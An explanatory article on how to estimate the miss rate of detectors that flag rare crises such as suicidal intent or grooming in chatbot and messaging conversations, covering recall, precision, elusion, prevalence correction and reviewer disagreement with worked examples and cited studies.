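# Estimating how many rare crises a detector misses

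## What a miss rate is and why it is hard to measure

A crisis detector is software that scans conversations for signs of a rare and serious harm. Chatbot companies use detectors to find users who may be suicidal. Messaging and social apps use them to find grooming, in which an adult wins a child's trust to abuse the child. A *crisis* here is any case of the harm the detector is meant to find.

A detector flags some harmless conversations and fails to flag some crises. An operator can count the false alarms by reading the flagged conversations, but the unflagged crises, called *misses* or *false negatives*, are among a much larger number of conversations that nobody has read. The *miss rate* is the number of misses divided by the number of all crises. Since the operator knows neither number, the rate has to be estimated, using methods that come from statistics, medicine and the law as much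 as from computing. Outsiders know even less. Partnership on AI (2026), a nonprofit that works with AI companies on shared guidance, describes chatbot products as detecting and responding to risk in different and often opaque ways.

### From text to flag

A typical detector takes a single message or the conversation so far and computes a score, for instance a number between 0 and 1, that is higher the more closely the text resembles known crises. If the score is above a threshold the operator has set, the detector flags the text, and the flag triggers some action. According to Anthropic, a small AI model scans active conversations on Claude.ai, and when it flags possible suicidal thoughts, a banner directs the user to helplines.

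Some detectors use two models in sequence. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes the one that runs alongside Ash, a chatbot built for mental-health support. The first model flags any message that might be relevant, a slower language model checks the flagged messages, and the app shows a crisis banner only if the second model confirms the risk. This prevents many needless banners, but either model can miss a real crisis.

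Lowering the threshold catches more crises but raises more false alarms. The European Commission's *Report on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2021/1232* (2025), which covers scanning for child sexual abuse, notes that providers can set this balance to suit their service. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) says the company was adjusting its thresholds after ChatGPT let through some content it should have blocked, usually because a classifier had underestimated the content's severity.

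### A million conversations

Suppose a service handles 1,000,000 conversations, of which 1,000 are crises. Its detector flags 800 of the crises. It also flags 9,990 (1%) of the 999,000 harmless conversations.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis | 800 (true positives) | 200 (misses) | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 9,990 (false alarms) | 989,010 (true negatives) | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,790 | 989,210 | 1,000,000 |

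*Prevalence*, the share of all cases that are crises, is 0.1% here, a made-up but plausible figure. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. On Ash, where one would expect a higher rate, clinicians found signs of suicidal thoughts or self-injury in 6 of 600 randomly sampled conversations.

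The detector's *recall*, the share of crises that it flags, is 80%. (Medicine calls this sensitivity.) Its *specificity*, the share of harmless cases that it leaves alone, is 99%. Four other measures come out of the same table:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate | 200 misses ÷ 1,000 crises | 20% |
| Precision | 800 flagged crises ÷ 10,790 flags | 7.4% |
| Elusion rate | 200 misses ÷ 989,210 unflagged conversations | 0.02%, or 1 in 4,946 |
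| Misses per conversation | 200 misses ÷ 1,000,000 conversations | 0.02% |

Precision is low mainly because crises are so rare that even 1% of the harmless conversations outnumbers them. Confusing the miss rate with the elusion rate is a more serious problem, because the miss rate is about a thousand times larger even though both count the same 200 misses. The miss rate divides them by the number of crises, which gives a person in crisis a 1 in 5 chance of going unnoticed. The elusion rate divides them by the number of unflagged conversations, so a reviewer who opens one of those at random has a 1 in 4,946 chance of finding a crisis.

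The word *elusion* comes from legal document search, where each side in a lawsuit has to find the relevant items among perhaps millions of emails. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) defines it as the proportion of relevant documents in the part of the collection that nobody reviewed. To get from elusion to the miss rate, one needs two more numbers:

$$\text{miss rate} = \frac{e \times U}{e \times U + T}$$

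Here *e* is the elusion rate, *U* the number of unflagged cases and *T* the number of crises that the detector flagged. The law firm Sidley recounts a US case in which a sample of almost 2,400 discarded documents contained two relevant ones, an elusion rate of 0.08%. The discard pile held about 660,000 documents, so the court's special master estimated that about 530 relevant ones remained in it. The miss rate then depends on *T*, which in this case is the number of relevant documents the search found. It would be about 1% if *T* were 50,000 and more than 50% if *T* were 500.

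### Four things called an error rate

The operator of the detector in the running example could truthfully publish an error rate of 20%, 92.6% or 0.02%, because people use the term in all three senses.

The 92.6% is the share of flags that are false alarms, or 1 minus precision. EU rules define the error rate this way for services that voluntarily scan messages for child sexual abuse. Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026) reported that EU countries allowed this scanning again in July 2026, until 2028, with an exemption for end-to-end encrypted apps. The reporting form in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2916* (2024) divides the number of flagged items that human reviewers reject by the number of all flagged items. This rate does not count misses, so a service that missed nearly all the grooming on its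 platform could report an error rate close to zero.

The elusion rate is often called the "false negative rate", which most statisticians would take to mean the miss rate. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (Wei, Zufall and Jia, 2024) uses the term for the share of still-visible posts that break the rules. The two rates differed greatly in the paper's test of a simple keyword filter on 1.7 million news comments, about 100,000 of them toxic. The filter removed 57,000 comments, of which roughly 33,000 were toxic. Of the comments that remained, 4.1% were toxic (the elusion rate), but the filter had missed 67% of all the toxic comments (the miss rate).

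Misses per conversation are also reported as a "false-negative rate". In the Ash study, clinicians found six crises among 600 random conversations, and the chatbot had given crisis resources in all six. From zero failures in 600, Stamatis and colleagues derive an upper 95% bound of 0.50% on the "false-negative rate". That bound is valid for failures per conversation, but 99% of the conversations contained no crisis to miss. For the crises alone, the method that the paper applies elsewhere to a six-out-of-six result gives a true success rate that could be as low as 54%, so the chatbot could be failing in nearly half of all crises.

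A detector can be highly accurate and still miss most of the cases it is meant to find. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to report "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation, and Wei and colleagues object that the law doesn't define either term. Their keyword filter was nearly 95% accurate but missed two thirds of the toxic comments. The detector in the running example classifies 98.98% of conversations correctly, which is lower than the 99.9% that a detector would achieve by never flagging anything.

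People who search documents for a living have had the same confusion over terms. *The Grossman–Cormack Glossary of Technology-Assisted Review* (Grossman and Cormack, 2013) set out a common vocabulary because loose terms had made it hard to compare methods or check vendors' claims.

### Why precision is cheap and recall is not

To measure precision, an operator has people read a random sample of flagged conversations. In the running example, 500 flagged conversations would contain about 37 crises, enough for a fair estimate, assuming the readers agree on what a crisis is. Many operators already have this information because people routinely review the flags.

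Calculating recall also requires counting the misses, which are scattered through 989,210 unflagged conversations. A random sample of 500 would contain 0.1 crises on average. Nine times out of ten, the readers would find none and learn very little.

The flagged conversations don't show how many crises the detector missed. Suppose it had missed 2,000 crises instead of 200, with everything it flagged staying the same. Precision would still be 7.4%, but the miss rate would be 71%. The elusion rate would be ten times higher but still only 0.2%, and readers who went through 500 unflagged conversations would have a better than one in three chance of finding no crises.

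People who judge a search only by the documents it flagged can overestimate how much it found. *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery* (Grossman and Cormack, 2020) describes a 1985 experiment in which David Blair and M. E. Maron had lawyers and paralegals search the documents from a train accident case for 51 topics. The searchers continued until they believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant documents, but on average they had found 20%. Their precision was 79%, meaning that most of the documents they retrieved were relevant, which could easily have felt like success. Grossman and Cormack note that people often mistake high precision for high recall.

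### What counts as one case

The running example counts conversations, but it could have counted messages, users, or episodes (stretches of days or weeks in which one person stays at risk). If all five of a user's messages in a conversation show suicidal intent and the detector flags only the fifth, it misses four of the five messages but does not miss the conversation. Counting messages somewhat unfairly penalizes a detector for needing context, while counting conversations hides the delay, which could be what matters.

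Converting a miss rate from one unit to another requires knowing how the misses cluster. Suppose the 1,000 crisis conversations come from 500 users, two each. If the 200 misses fall on 200 different people, each of them is flagged in their other conversation, and the miss rate by user is zero. If the misses fall at random, about 4% of users are missed both times. If they all fall on the same 100 people, perhaps because those people write about their distress indirectly, the miss rate by user is 20%. The clustered case seems the most worrying, and it is plausible.

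If each harmless conversation has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, a user who has 50 of them has about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. So measuring by a larger unit, such as a user instead of a conversation, tends to make specificity look worse and recall look better.

Published figures use different units. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs. Because the two figures also cover different signs, the difference in units doesn't fully explain the gap. The EU form counts abuse images by item of content and grooming by user account.

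### When the detector misses and the chatbot does not

When the detector misses a crisis, the chatbot may still respond well on its own. An *end-to-end failure* is a crisis in which neither the detector nor the chatbot gave the intended help.

The Ash study is unusual in measuring both. Stamatis and colleagues, most of whom work for the company that makes Ash, drew 20,000 conversations at random from users who had agreed to share their data. A separate language model, the "judge", checked each conversation four times for suicidal thoughts or self-injury and flagged 800. The app's own detector had caught 456 of these. Psychologists read the other 344 and confirmed 80 as real. In 77 of the 80, the chatbot had already given crisis resources. One user, for example, set up a private code for talking about suicidal thoughts. The detector missed messages written only in the code, but the chatbot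 recognised the code and offered help.

The detector missed 80 crises, and the whole system failed in three, all about self-injury and not suicide. The rates are harder to determine. If all 456 detections were real crises and the judge overlooked nothing, the detector's miss rate was 80 out of 536, or 15%, and the end-to-end failure rate was 3 out of 536, or 0.6%. The paper's headline figure of 0.38% is 3 out of all 800 flagged conversations, including 264 that the psychologists had found harmless. Its methods section defines the end-to-end rate over confirmed crises, which would give 3 out of 80, or 3.75%, but this excludes every crisis the detector caught. Counting by episode might also reduce the three failures to one, because in two of them the chatbot gave the same user crisis resources in another session.

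How the recall of a system's parts combines depends on whether catching a crisis requires all of them to work or only one. Legal search requires all of them. Grossman and Cormack point out that if a keyword filter lets through 70% of the relevant documents and the reviewer recognises 70% of those, the end-to-end recall is 49%. Grooming detection that ends with a human moderator works the same way. If the detector has 80% recall and the moderator recognises 80% of the real cases it flags, the system misses 360 of the 1,000 crises in the running example, 200 at the detector and 160 at the moderator.

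When a banner and a chatbot can each offer help, only one of them has to work, so fewer crises go without help. Suppose the detector misses 200 out of 1,000 crises and the chatbot alone fails to offer help in 10%, or 100. If the chatbot's failures are independent of the detector's, both fail in 2% of crises, or 20 out of 1,000. But the messages a detector misses are likely to be veiled and ambiguous, and a chatbot may well fail on the same ones. In the worst case, all 100 of the chatbot's failures are among the detector's 200 misses, and the end-to-end failure rate is 10%.

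## How rarity lowers precision and distorts prevalence estimates

The detector in the running example flags 80% of crises and only 1% of harmless conversations, yet just 7.4% of its flags are crises. Bayes' rule connects these numbers. Write *p* for prevalence, *r* for recall and *s* for specificity. Out of all conversations, a share *rp* are crises that the detector flags, and a share (1 − *s*)(1 − *p*) are harmless ones that it flags by mistake. Precision is the first share divided by the sum of both:

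$$\text{precision} = \frac{rp}{rp + (1-s)(1-p)}$$

The table applies the formula to the same detector on four services, each with a million conversations.

| Prevalence | Crises | Crises flagged | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100,000 | 80,000 | 9,000 | 90% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 8,000 | 9,900 | 45% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 800 | 9,990 | 7.4% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 80 | 9,999 | 0.8% |

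The number of false alarms hardly changes from row to row, because nearly all conversations on all four services are harmless. The number of crises falls tenfold with each row, and once prevalence is well below 1%, precision falls almost as fast.

The rule is easier to use with odds. The odds that a flagged conversation is a crisis equal the odds before the flag multiplied by the *positive likelihood ratio*, which is recall divided by the false-alarm rate (1 minus specificity). Here the ratio is 0.8 ÷ 0.01 = 80, so a flag raises the odds from 1 to 999 to 80 to 999. Fanshawe and Fazel (2021), in *The ‘double whammy’ of low prevalence in clinical risk prediction*, calculate that when prevalence is 1%, a test needs a ratio of 11 to reach a precision of 10% and a ratio of 99 to reach 50%. When prevalence is 0.1%, a precision of 50% requires a ratio of 999. A detector with 80% recall can reach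 that ratio only if it flags no more than about one in 1,250 harmless conversations.

Improving recall raises precision only slightly. If the detector caught every crisis but still raised false alarms in 1% of harmless conversations, its precision would rise from 7.4% to 9.1%. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1%, with recall unchanged, would raise precision to 44%.

### Recall and the mix of cases

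Recall is calculated from crises alone, so it doesn't directly depend on prevalence. If the running example had ten times as many crises of the same kinds, the detector would flag 8,000 out of 10,000, and its recall would still be 80%.

Recall can change when the mix of crises changes. Suppose 800 of the 1,000 crises are explicit and the detector flags 90% of them, while the other 200 are veiled and it flags 40%. Overall recall is 80%. On a service where half the crises are veiled, the same detector would have a recall of 65%, whatever the prevalence there.

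The choice of cases can greatly affect measured recall in studies of suicide risk. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) pooled results from 53 studies of software that predicts who will die by suicide or need hospital treatment for self-harm. Average recall for self-harm was 82% in case-control studies, where researchers select people who harmed themselves and a comparison group who did not, and 46% in cohort studies, which follow everyone in some population. Different thresholds may explain part of the gap, since specificity was also lower in the case-control studies (91% against 95%). But some case-control studies involved an easy task, such as one by Cansel that compared emergency patients who had attempted suicide with healthy people.

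Precision carries over from such studies even less well, because the researchers choose the prevalence. Spittal and colleagues list a 2023 study by Edgcomb of 600 children in emergency departments, 47% of them self-harm cases, in which precision was 90%. At a prevalence of 1%, the same recall and specificity would give a precision under 10%. *The use of machine learning on administrative and survey data* (2024) found an average precision of 41% across 46 articles, with a range from 2% to 100%. Prevalence chosen by researchers probably helps explain that average too. The review also included models for suicidal thoughts, which are much more common than suicides.

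### Why a useless detector looks accurate

Accuracy, the share of all cases that a detector classifies correctly, is an average of recall and specificity weighted by prevalence:

$$\text{accuracy} = rp + s(1-p)$$

At a prevalence of 0.1%, recall has a weight of only one in a thousand in overall accuracy. A detector that never flags anything can therefore be 99.9% accurate, and raising its recall to 100% with no false alarms would add only 0.1 percentage points.

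*Negative predictive value*, the share of unflagged cases that are harmless, equals 1 minus the elusion rate and has the same weakness. It is 99.98% for the detector in the running example and 99.9% for one that never flags, even though the second misses 800 more crises.

Some published models have a high negative predictive value but miss most cases. Spittal and colleagues' table includes a 2020 model by Zheng, tested on 112,095 US hospital patients, with a negative predictive value of 99.8% and a recall of 6.9%. About 0.2% of the patients harmed themselves, so a model that flagged nobody would have had the same negative predictive value. This comparison can also reveal errors in published figures. For self-harm, Spittal and colleagues give pooled negative predictive values of 90% and 96% at a base rate of 2.1%. Those can't be right, because flagging nobody would give 97.9%.

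### Trading misses for false alarms

As an operator lowers the threshold, each extra crisis caught usually brings more false alarms than the last. The table adds two settings to the running example, with invented but typical numbers.

| Threshold | Crises flagged | Misses | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 500 | 500 | 999 | 33% |
| Middle | 800 | 200 | 9,990 | 7.4% |
| Low | 950 | 50 | 49,950 | 1.9% |

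Going from high to middle costs about 30 false alarms for each additional crisis. Going from middle to low costs about 270.

A model for US veterans leaving psychiatric hospitals has a similar curve. In *Predicting suicide death among veterans after psychiatric hospitalization using transformer based models* (2025), the 5% of patients with the highest scores included 45% of those who died by suicide within 180 days. The top 10% included 79%, and the top 20% included 91%. Precision at these three cutoffs was 1.6%, 1.4% and 0.8%. These figures imply about 18 suicides per 10,000 patients. In a group of that size, flagging the 500 patients with the highest scores would identify about eight of the 18, and flagging the next 500 would identify about six more. Flagging another 1,000 would add only about two, or one for every 480 or so extra flags.

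The right threshold depends on how serious a miss is compared with a false alarm, so a recall figure is of little use without the false-alarm rate at the same threshold.

### From flag rate to prevalence

Companies often want to know how common crises are among their users, but the share of conversations that a detector flags can overstate this. In the running example, the detector flags 1.079% of conversations, more than ten times the true prevalence, because most flags are false alarms.

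In 1978 Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction. The flag rate *f* is the sum of the two shares in Bayes' rule, *f* = *rp* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *p*). Solving for *p* gives

$$p = \frac{f + s - 1}{r + s - 1}$$

The numerator subtracts the flags expected if every conversation were harmless, and the denominator scales up the remainder to account for misses. In the running example, this gives (0.01079 − 0.01) ÷ 0.79 = 0.001, the true prevalence of 0.1%.

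But the answer is extremely sensitive to specificity when crises are rare. Here is what the formula returns for the same 1.079% of flags under different assumptions:

| Assumed specificity | Assumed recall | Estimated prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| 99.05% | 80% | 0.16% |
| 99% | 80% | 0.10% |
| 98.95% | 80% | 0.04% |
| 98.9% | 80% | below zero |
| 99% | 70% | 0.11% |
| 99% | 90% | 0.09% |

An error of 0.05 percentage points in specificity cuts the estimate by more than half, while an error of 10 percentage points in recall barely changes it. When the formula returns a negative number, researchers usually report zero, as Ge, Zhang and colleagues (2023) do in *Utilizing a Capture-Recapture Strategy to Accelerate Infectious Disease Surveillance*. Such a zero is a sign that the assumed specificity was too low or the sample too small, and is poor evidence that there are no crises.

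An operator who measured specificity on a separate test set would need about 150,000 harmless conversations to pin it down to within 0.05 points, and even then the test conversations might differ from real ones. Reading a sample of the flags is much cheaper. Once precision is known, specificity drops out:

$$p = \frac{f \times \text{precision}}{r}$$

If people read 500 flags and find 37 crises, the estimated prevalence is 0.1%, with a sampling range of roughly 0.07% to 0.13%. Both figures assume 80% recall. If recall were really 40%, the prevalence would be 0.2%, and the operator couldn't tell from the flags. The operator therefore needs the miss rate to estimate prevalence this way, and can't work out the miss rate from the result because the calculation already assumes it.

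### What OpenAI's estimates can bear

OpenAI called its October 2025 figures, 0.15% of weekly users and 0.05% of messages, an initial analysis. It warned that with events this rare, small differences in measurement can significantly affect the reported numbers, and that its estimates might change materially as its methods developed. The table above suggests the warning is justified.

OpenAI adds in a footnote that it must tolerate some false positives to get useful recall, and compares its task to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. That rate is the bottom row of the first table, and also the share of messages in which OpenAI saw possible signs of psychosis or mania.

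The post doesn't include the recall or precision of the system behind the estimates, or whether OpenAI corrected them for its errors. Such a correction could raise or lower the estimates. Suppose the published figure of 0.05% of messages were the share that a detector flagged. If the detector had 80% recall and raised false alarms on 0.04% of harmless messages, the true share would be 0.0125%, a quarter of the published figure. With 50% recall and false alarms on 0.01% of harmless messages, it would be 0.08%. The flagged share equals the true share only when precision equals recall. OpenAI's remark about tolerating false positives may mean that precision is lower than recall, in which case an uncorrected figure would be too high.

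These differences represent many people. Dawn's *Over a million people every week show ‘suicidal intent’ on ChatGPT* (2025) multiplied 0.15% by the 800 million people who then used ChatGPT weekly and got about 1.2 million. False alarms on 0.05% of users would account for 400,000 of that 1.2 million. It seems hard to doubt that ChatGPT has a very large number of suicidal users, but a later estimate of 0.1% or 0.2%, for example, could reflect a change in the detector as easily as a change in the users.

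### The precision of suicide prediction models

Most of the evidence on precision comes from hospitals and health insurers, whose models use medical records to predict suicide or self-harm over the following months. Forecasting these events is harder than recognising suicidal intent in a conversation because, as Fanshawe and Fazel note, most patients with suicidal thoughts do not die by suicide. A patient counted as a false positive may have been in real distress, so the figures below are weak evidence of how often a chatbot's detector is wrong.

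*Prediction Models for Suicide Attempts and Deaths* (Belsher, Smolenski et al., 2019) reviewed 64 models from studies with more than 14 million participants. Most were at least 80% accurate, but for deaths by suicide most had a precision of 1% or less. *Meta-analysis of the strength of exploratory suicide prediction models* (Corke, Mullin et al., 2021) estimated that 34 out of 35 predictions of suicide were false positives and that the models missed more than half of all suicides.

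Spittal and colleagues found an average precision of 6% for suicide and 17% for self-harm in cohort studies. The 6% depends on the assumption that 0.7% of the population die by suicide in a year. In the general population, where they put the annual rate at 0.01%, models with the same likelihood ratios would have a precision of at most 0.1%. Among people who have just left hospital after self-harm, 16% of whom harm themselves again within a year, precision for repeat self-harm would be 53% to 66%.

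Some models also give individual patients risk scores that are far too high. In *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide*, Seyedsalehi, Bailey and colleagues (2025) found that the developers of 41 of 167 models had rebalanced their training data so that rare outcomes looked more common. The developers then adjusted only one of the 41 back to the real prevalence.

### Does low precision make a flag useless?

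Spittal and colleagues conclude that these models are too inaccurate to screen patients or to decide who gets intensive care. They argue that expensive services would go largely to the wrong people. They propose instead assessing the needs of every patient who comes to hospital after self-harm and offering all of them aftercare. England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence also advises against using prediction tools for these patients, although Seyedsalehi and colleagues point out that the evidence review behind this advice covered only two studies.

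*Using Administrative Data to Predict Suicide After Psychiatric Hospitalization* (2020) describes two worries that critics have about the models. One is that false positives, which lower precision, expose many people to intrusion or coercion. The other is about misses, because critics fear that clinicians will take a low score as reassurance and deny help to someone who needs it.

The usual reply to the worry about low precision is that its importance depends on what happens after a flag. Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2024), in *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models*, argue that low precision may not be a problem if being flagged does no harm and the response has other benefits, though they accept that constant false alarms can lead staff to ignore them. *Complex modeling with detailed temporal predictors does not improve health records-based suicide risk prediction* (2023) argues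 that models this imprecise shouldn't be used for coercive decisions, such as who is held in hospital, but can help direct low-risk support.

In *Accuracy Requirements for Cost-effective Suicide Risk Prediction Among Primary Care Patients*, Ross, Zuromski and colleagues (2021) simulated US primary care patients to estimate how precise a model must be for a prevention programme to be cost-effective. They counted a programme as cost-effective if it cost at most $150,000 per year of healthy life gained. A safety plan with follow-up phone calls, at $96 per patient, needed a precision of 0.07% for suicide deaths, and cognitive behavioural therapy, at $1,088, needed 0.2%. Some existing models exceed both thresholds. In *Predicting Suicide Attempts and Suicide Deaths Following Outpatient Visits* (2018), 0.26% of the patients with the top 5% of scores died by suicide within 90 days, but these were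 mental health patients, so the comparison with primary care is loose.

Spittal and colleagues answer that a programme can be cost-effective and still miss most of the people it is meant to help. Ross and colleagues' results support this. With a recall of 25% and a specificity of 95%, the phone calls would lower the suicide rate from 15.3 to 14.8 per 100,000 people a year, and the therapy to 13.7.

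Much of this dispute comes from comparing the models with different alternatives. Ross and colleagues compare a flag with usual care, in which most people get nothing extra, and by that comparison even a poor model can help. Spittal and colleagues compare it with helping everyone, which is realistic for patients already in hospital after self-harm. A chatbot operator can't realistically phone every user, so the comparison with usual care seems closer to its situation.

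The operator can then work out how much precision a response needs. Let *B* be the benefit of responding to a real crisis and *C* the harm from responding to a false alarm. Responding is worthwhile when precision is above *C* ÷ (*B* + *C*). If an unneeded helpline banner does a hundredth as much harm as a needed one does good, the break-even point is about 1%. If a false alert to a relative does a quarter as much harm as a real one does good, the break-even point is 20%.

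The test applies to the extra flags that a lower threshold adds, which are less likely to be crises than the average flag. In the example, only 0.4% of the flags added between the middle and low thresholds are crises, so on these values the operator should have stopped lowering the threshold sooner, even though the overall precision of 1.9% at the low threshold would seem to justify the banner.

Where a response needs high precision, an operator can have people check the flags first. OpenAI does this for Trusted Contact, an optional ChatGPT feature that can notify a friend or relative the user has chosen (*Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT*, 2026). According to IT Brief UK, a notification goes out only after both automated systems and trained reviewers have been involved, and OpenAI acknowledges that it may not always reflect what the person is experiencing. Suppose reviewers read all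 10,790 flags in the running example, confirm 80% of the real crises and wrongly confirm 1% of the false alarms. Precision rises from 7.4% to 86%, but the reviewers, like the moderator in the earlier grooming example, add misses of their own by rejecting 160 real crises.

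## Who decides what was a crisis, and how reviewers err

The calculations so far require knowing which conversations are crises. In practice, somebody has to decide this using a procedure called the *reference standard*. The measured miss rate depends on which standard the operator chooses and how many mistakes people make when applying it.

### What counts as suicidal

A user might count as suicidal because a clinician judges so from their messages, because they say so in a questionnaire or interview, or because they later attempt or die by suicide. Which users count as missed depends on the standard used.

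| Reference standard | A miss is | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Expert reading of the text | An unflagged conversation in which a clinician sees suicidal intent | Risk that the person hides doesn't count |
| The person's own report | An unflagged user who reports suicidal thoughts in a questionnaire | People may deny such thoughts or not answer |
| Structured interview | An unflagged user whom a clinician finds suicidal after asking set questions | It is expensive, and people can conceal their thoughts here too |
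| Later attempt or death | An unflagged user who later attempts suicide or dies by it | Most suicidal people never make an attempt, and help given after a flag may prevent one |

Suppose 100 users would tell an interviewer that they have suicidal thoughts. Sixty of them write about it to a chatbot, whose detector flags 48. Recall is 80% if experts identify crises by reading the chats (48 of 60), but 48% if interviews identify them (48 of 100). If four of the 100 later attempt suicide and the detector had flagged two of them, recall by outcome is 50%. The other 46 flags then count as false alarms, even though everyone flagged had suicidal thoughts.

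A reviewer can't identify the 40 suicidal users who wrote nothing about being suicidal, because the reviewer sees the same text as the detector. The reviewer would mark their conversations as correctly unflagged, and would record a false alarm if the detector did flag one. Recall measured by reading therefore covers only the risk that people express. That is a fair test of a text detector, but it doesn't show how many suicidal users go unnoticed.

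Expert reading is the practical choice for most chatbot operators because they have little besides the text, but it is a poor substitute for the other standards. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* that clinicians normally draw on body language and a patient's long-term history, which a transcript lacks. They also cite a meta-analysis in which clinical judgement predicted suicide risk only marginally better than chance.

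### How often experts agree

OpenAI reports that clinicians reviewing ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time on whether a response was desirable. This figure doesn't measure how often they would agree on whether the user was in crisis.

Raw percentages like these are hard to interpret, because two people who answered at random would also agree some of the time. Cohen's *kappa* corrects for this:

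$$\kappa = \frac{A - E}{1 - E}$$

Here *A* is the observed agreement and *E* is the agreement expected if both reviewers answered at random but kept their usual proportions of yes and no. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If clinicians rated half of ChatGPT's responses desirable, *E* would be 50%, and OpenAI's range would correspond to kappas of 0.42 to 0.54. If they rated 80% desirable, *E* would be 68% and the kappas would be only 0.09 to 0.28.

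Reviewers in newer studies disagree widely. Jafari and colleagues had three psychiatrists rate 360 chatbot responses to invented mental-health messages. The consistency of the ratings, on a similar scale, was between 0.09 and 0.30, well below the commonly used minimum of 0.40. Ratings were least consistent for suicide and self-harm. Some psychiatrists consistently rated higher than others, by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale, so the differences weren't random. In interviews, one psychiatrist put safety first, another stressed keeping the user engaged, and the third stressed cultural context. Adding more raters wouldn't remove such differences.

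Reviewers agreed much more in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026). Three clinicians rated each of 90 simulated conversations, and their Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that allows more than two raters, was 0.77. The clinicians all worked for one company, trained together and filled in a form with 30 specific items, which probably explains much of the difference. But when two of them disagreed, the most common split was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm".

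Both studies are about how chatbots behave, but Bentley and colleagues also asked the clinicians how suicidal each simulated user seemed. About 72% of the ratings matched the level in the script, and 53 of the 59 that didn't match were lower. Either the clinicians underestimated the risk or the language models playing the users failed to convey it.

Nelson, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset*, report near-perfect agreement (kappa 0.99) between two clinicians who sorted 1,800 simulated messages into crises and non-crises. The task was easy because about 91% of the crisis messages were explicit and the harmless ones were about things like appointments and insurance. When two clinicians checked 794 messages from an existing Nvidia dataset on suicide and self-harm, they overturned 55 labels (6.9%).

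### Kappa when crises are rare

Half of Nelson and colleagues' messages were crises, and a kappa measured on such a set doesn't apply to real traffic. Two reviewers who each independently mislabel 0.25% of cases would get a kappa of 0.99 on that set. The table shows how the same two reviewers would perform at other prevalences.

| Prevalence | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.5% | 0.99 |
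| 10% | 99.5% | 0.97 |
| 1% | 99.5% | 0.80 |
| 0.1% | 99.5% | 0.28 |

Kappa falls when nearly everything is harmless because two people then agree on nearly everything by chance, and their few disagreements make up most of what remains after chance agreement is subtracted. The low value is a useful warning because, at 0.1% prevalence, about 71% of the conversations each reviewer labels as crises are harmless. But it does not mean that these reviewers are less skilled than a pair who scored 0.8 on a balanced test set.

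A simpler measure is *overlap*, the number of cases that both reviewers call positive divided by the number that at least one calls positive. It ignores the many cases that both call harmless. *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* (Cormack and Grossman, 2026) collects figures from legal document review, where overlap between different professional reviewers ranged from 16% to 35%. Even when a single expert judged the same documents at different times, the overlap was only 60% to 81%.

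In one reanalysed case, junior reviewers rejected 34% of the documents that an expert considered relevant, and the expert rejected 61% of those the juniors had accepted. By the expert's standard, even a perfect system would have a recall of at most about two thirds after those juniors screened its results.

### What reviewer errors do to the miss rate

Reviewers who wrongly label just 0.1% of harmless conversations as crises can halve a detector's measured recall. In the running example, if they read all 989,210 unflagged conversations and recognise the 200 real misses, their errors add 989 false misses. Measured recall then falls from 80% to 800 ÷ (800 + 200 + 989), or about 40%.

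The same error rate among the flagged conversations would add only about 10 false crises, because that pile contains far fewer harmless conversations. The next table varies both kinds of reviewer error in the unflagged pile and assumes all labels in the flagged pile are correct.

| Real misses recognised | Harmless conversations labelled as crises | Misses counted | Apparent recall |
|---|---|---|---|
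| 100% | 0% | 200 | 80% |
| 100% | 0.01% | 299 | 73% |
| 100% | 0.1% | 1,189 | 40% |
| 50% | 0% | 100 | 89% |
| 50% | 0.01% | 199 | 80% |

Reviewers who overlook crises make the detector look better, as in the fourth row. In the last row, the two kinds of error happen to cancel out, so the estimate is correct.

Overlooking crises distorts estimated recall only if reviewers overlook a larger share in one pile than in the other. If they overlooked half of the crises in each pile, they would count 400 flagged and 100 unflagged, and estimated recall would still be 80%. But they probably overlook a larger share in the unflagged pile. Crises there tend to be expressed less directly, and reviewers who know that the detector didn't flag a conversation may read it less carefully. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) warns that when reviewers know or can guess how documents were previously coded,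 the resulting error has no bound.

 An operator can guard against this by mixing flagged and unflagged conversations in a single queue, without marking which is which.

### Why people overlook rare things

People searching for something tend to miss it more often when it is rare, which psychologists call the *low-prevalence effect*. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes an artificial baggage-screening task in which the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%.

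The effect also appears among professionals at work. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of a hospital's radiologists over nine months, keeping cancers at about 1% of cases. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six of them later read the same 100 cases in a laboratory, where half the cases were cancers, they missed 12%. The settings also differed in other ways, but the radiologists presumably had more reason to be careful with what they took to be real patients. If reviewers overlooked 30% of the misses in the running example, they would count 140 instead of 200, and apparent recall would be 85%.

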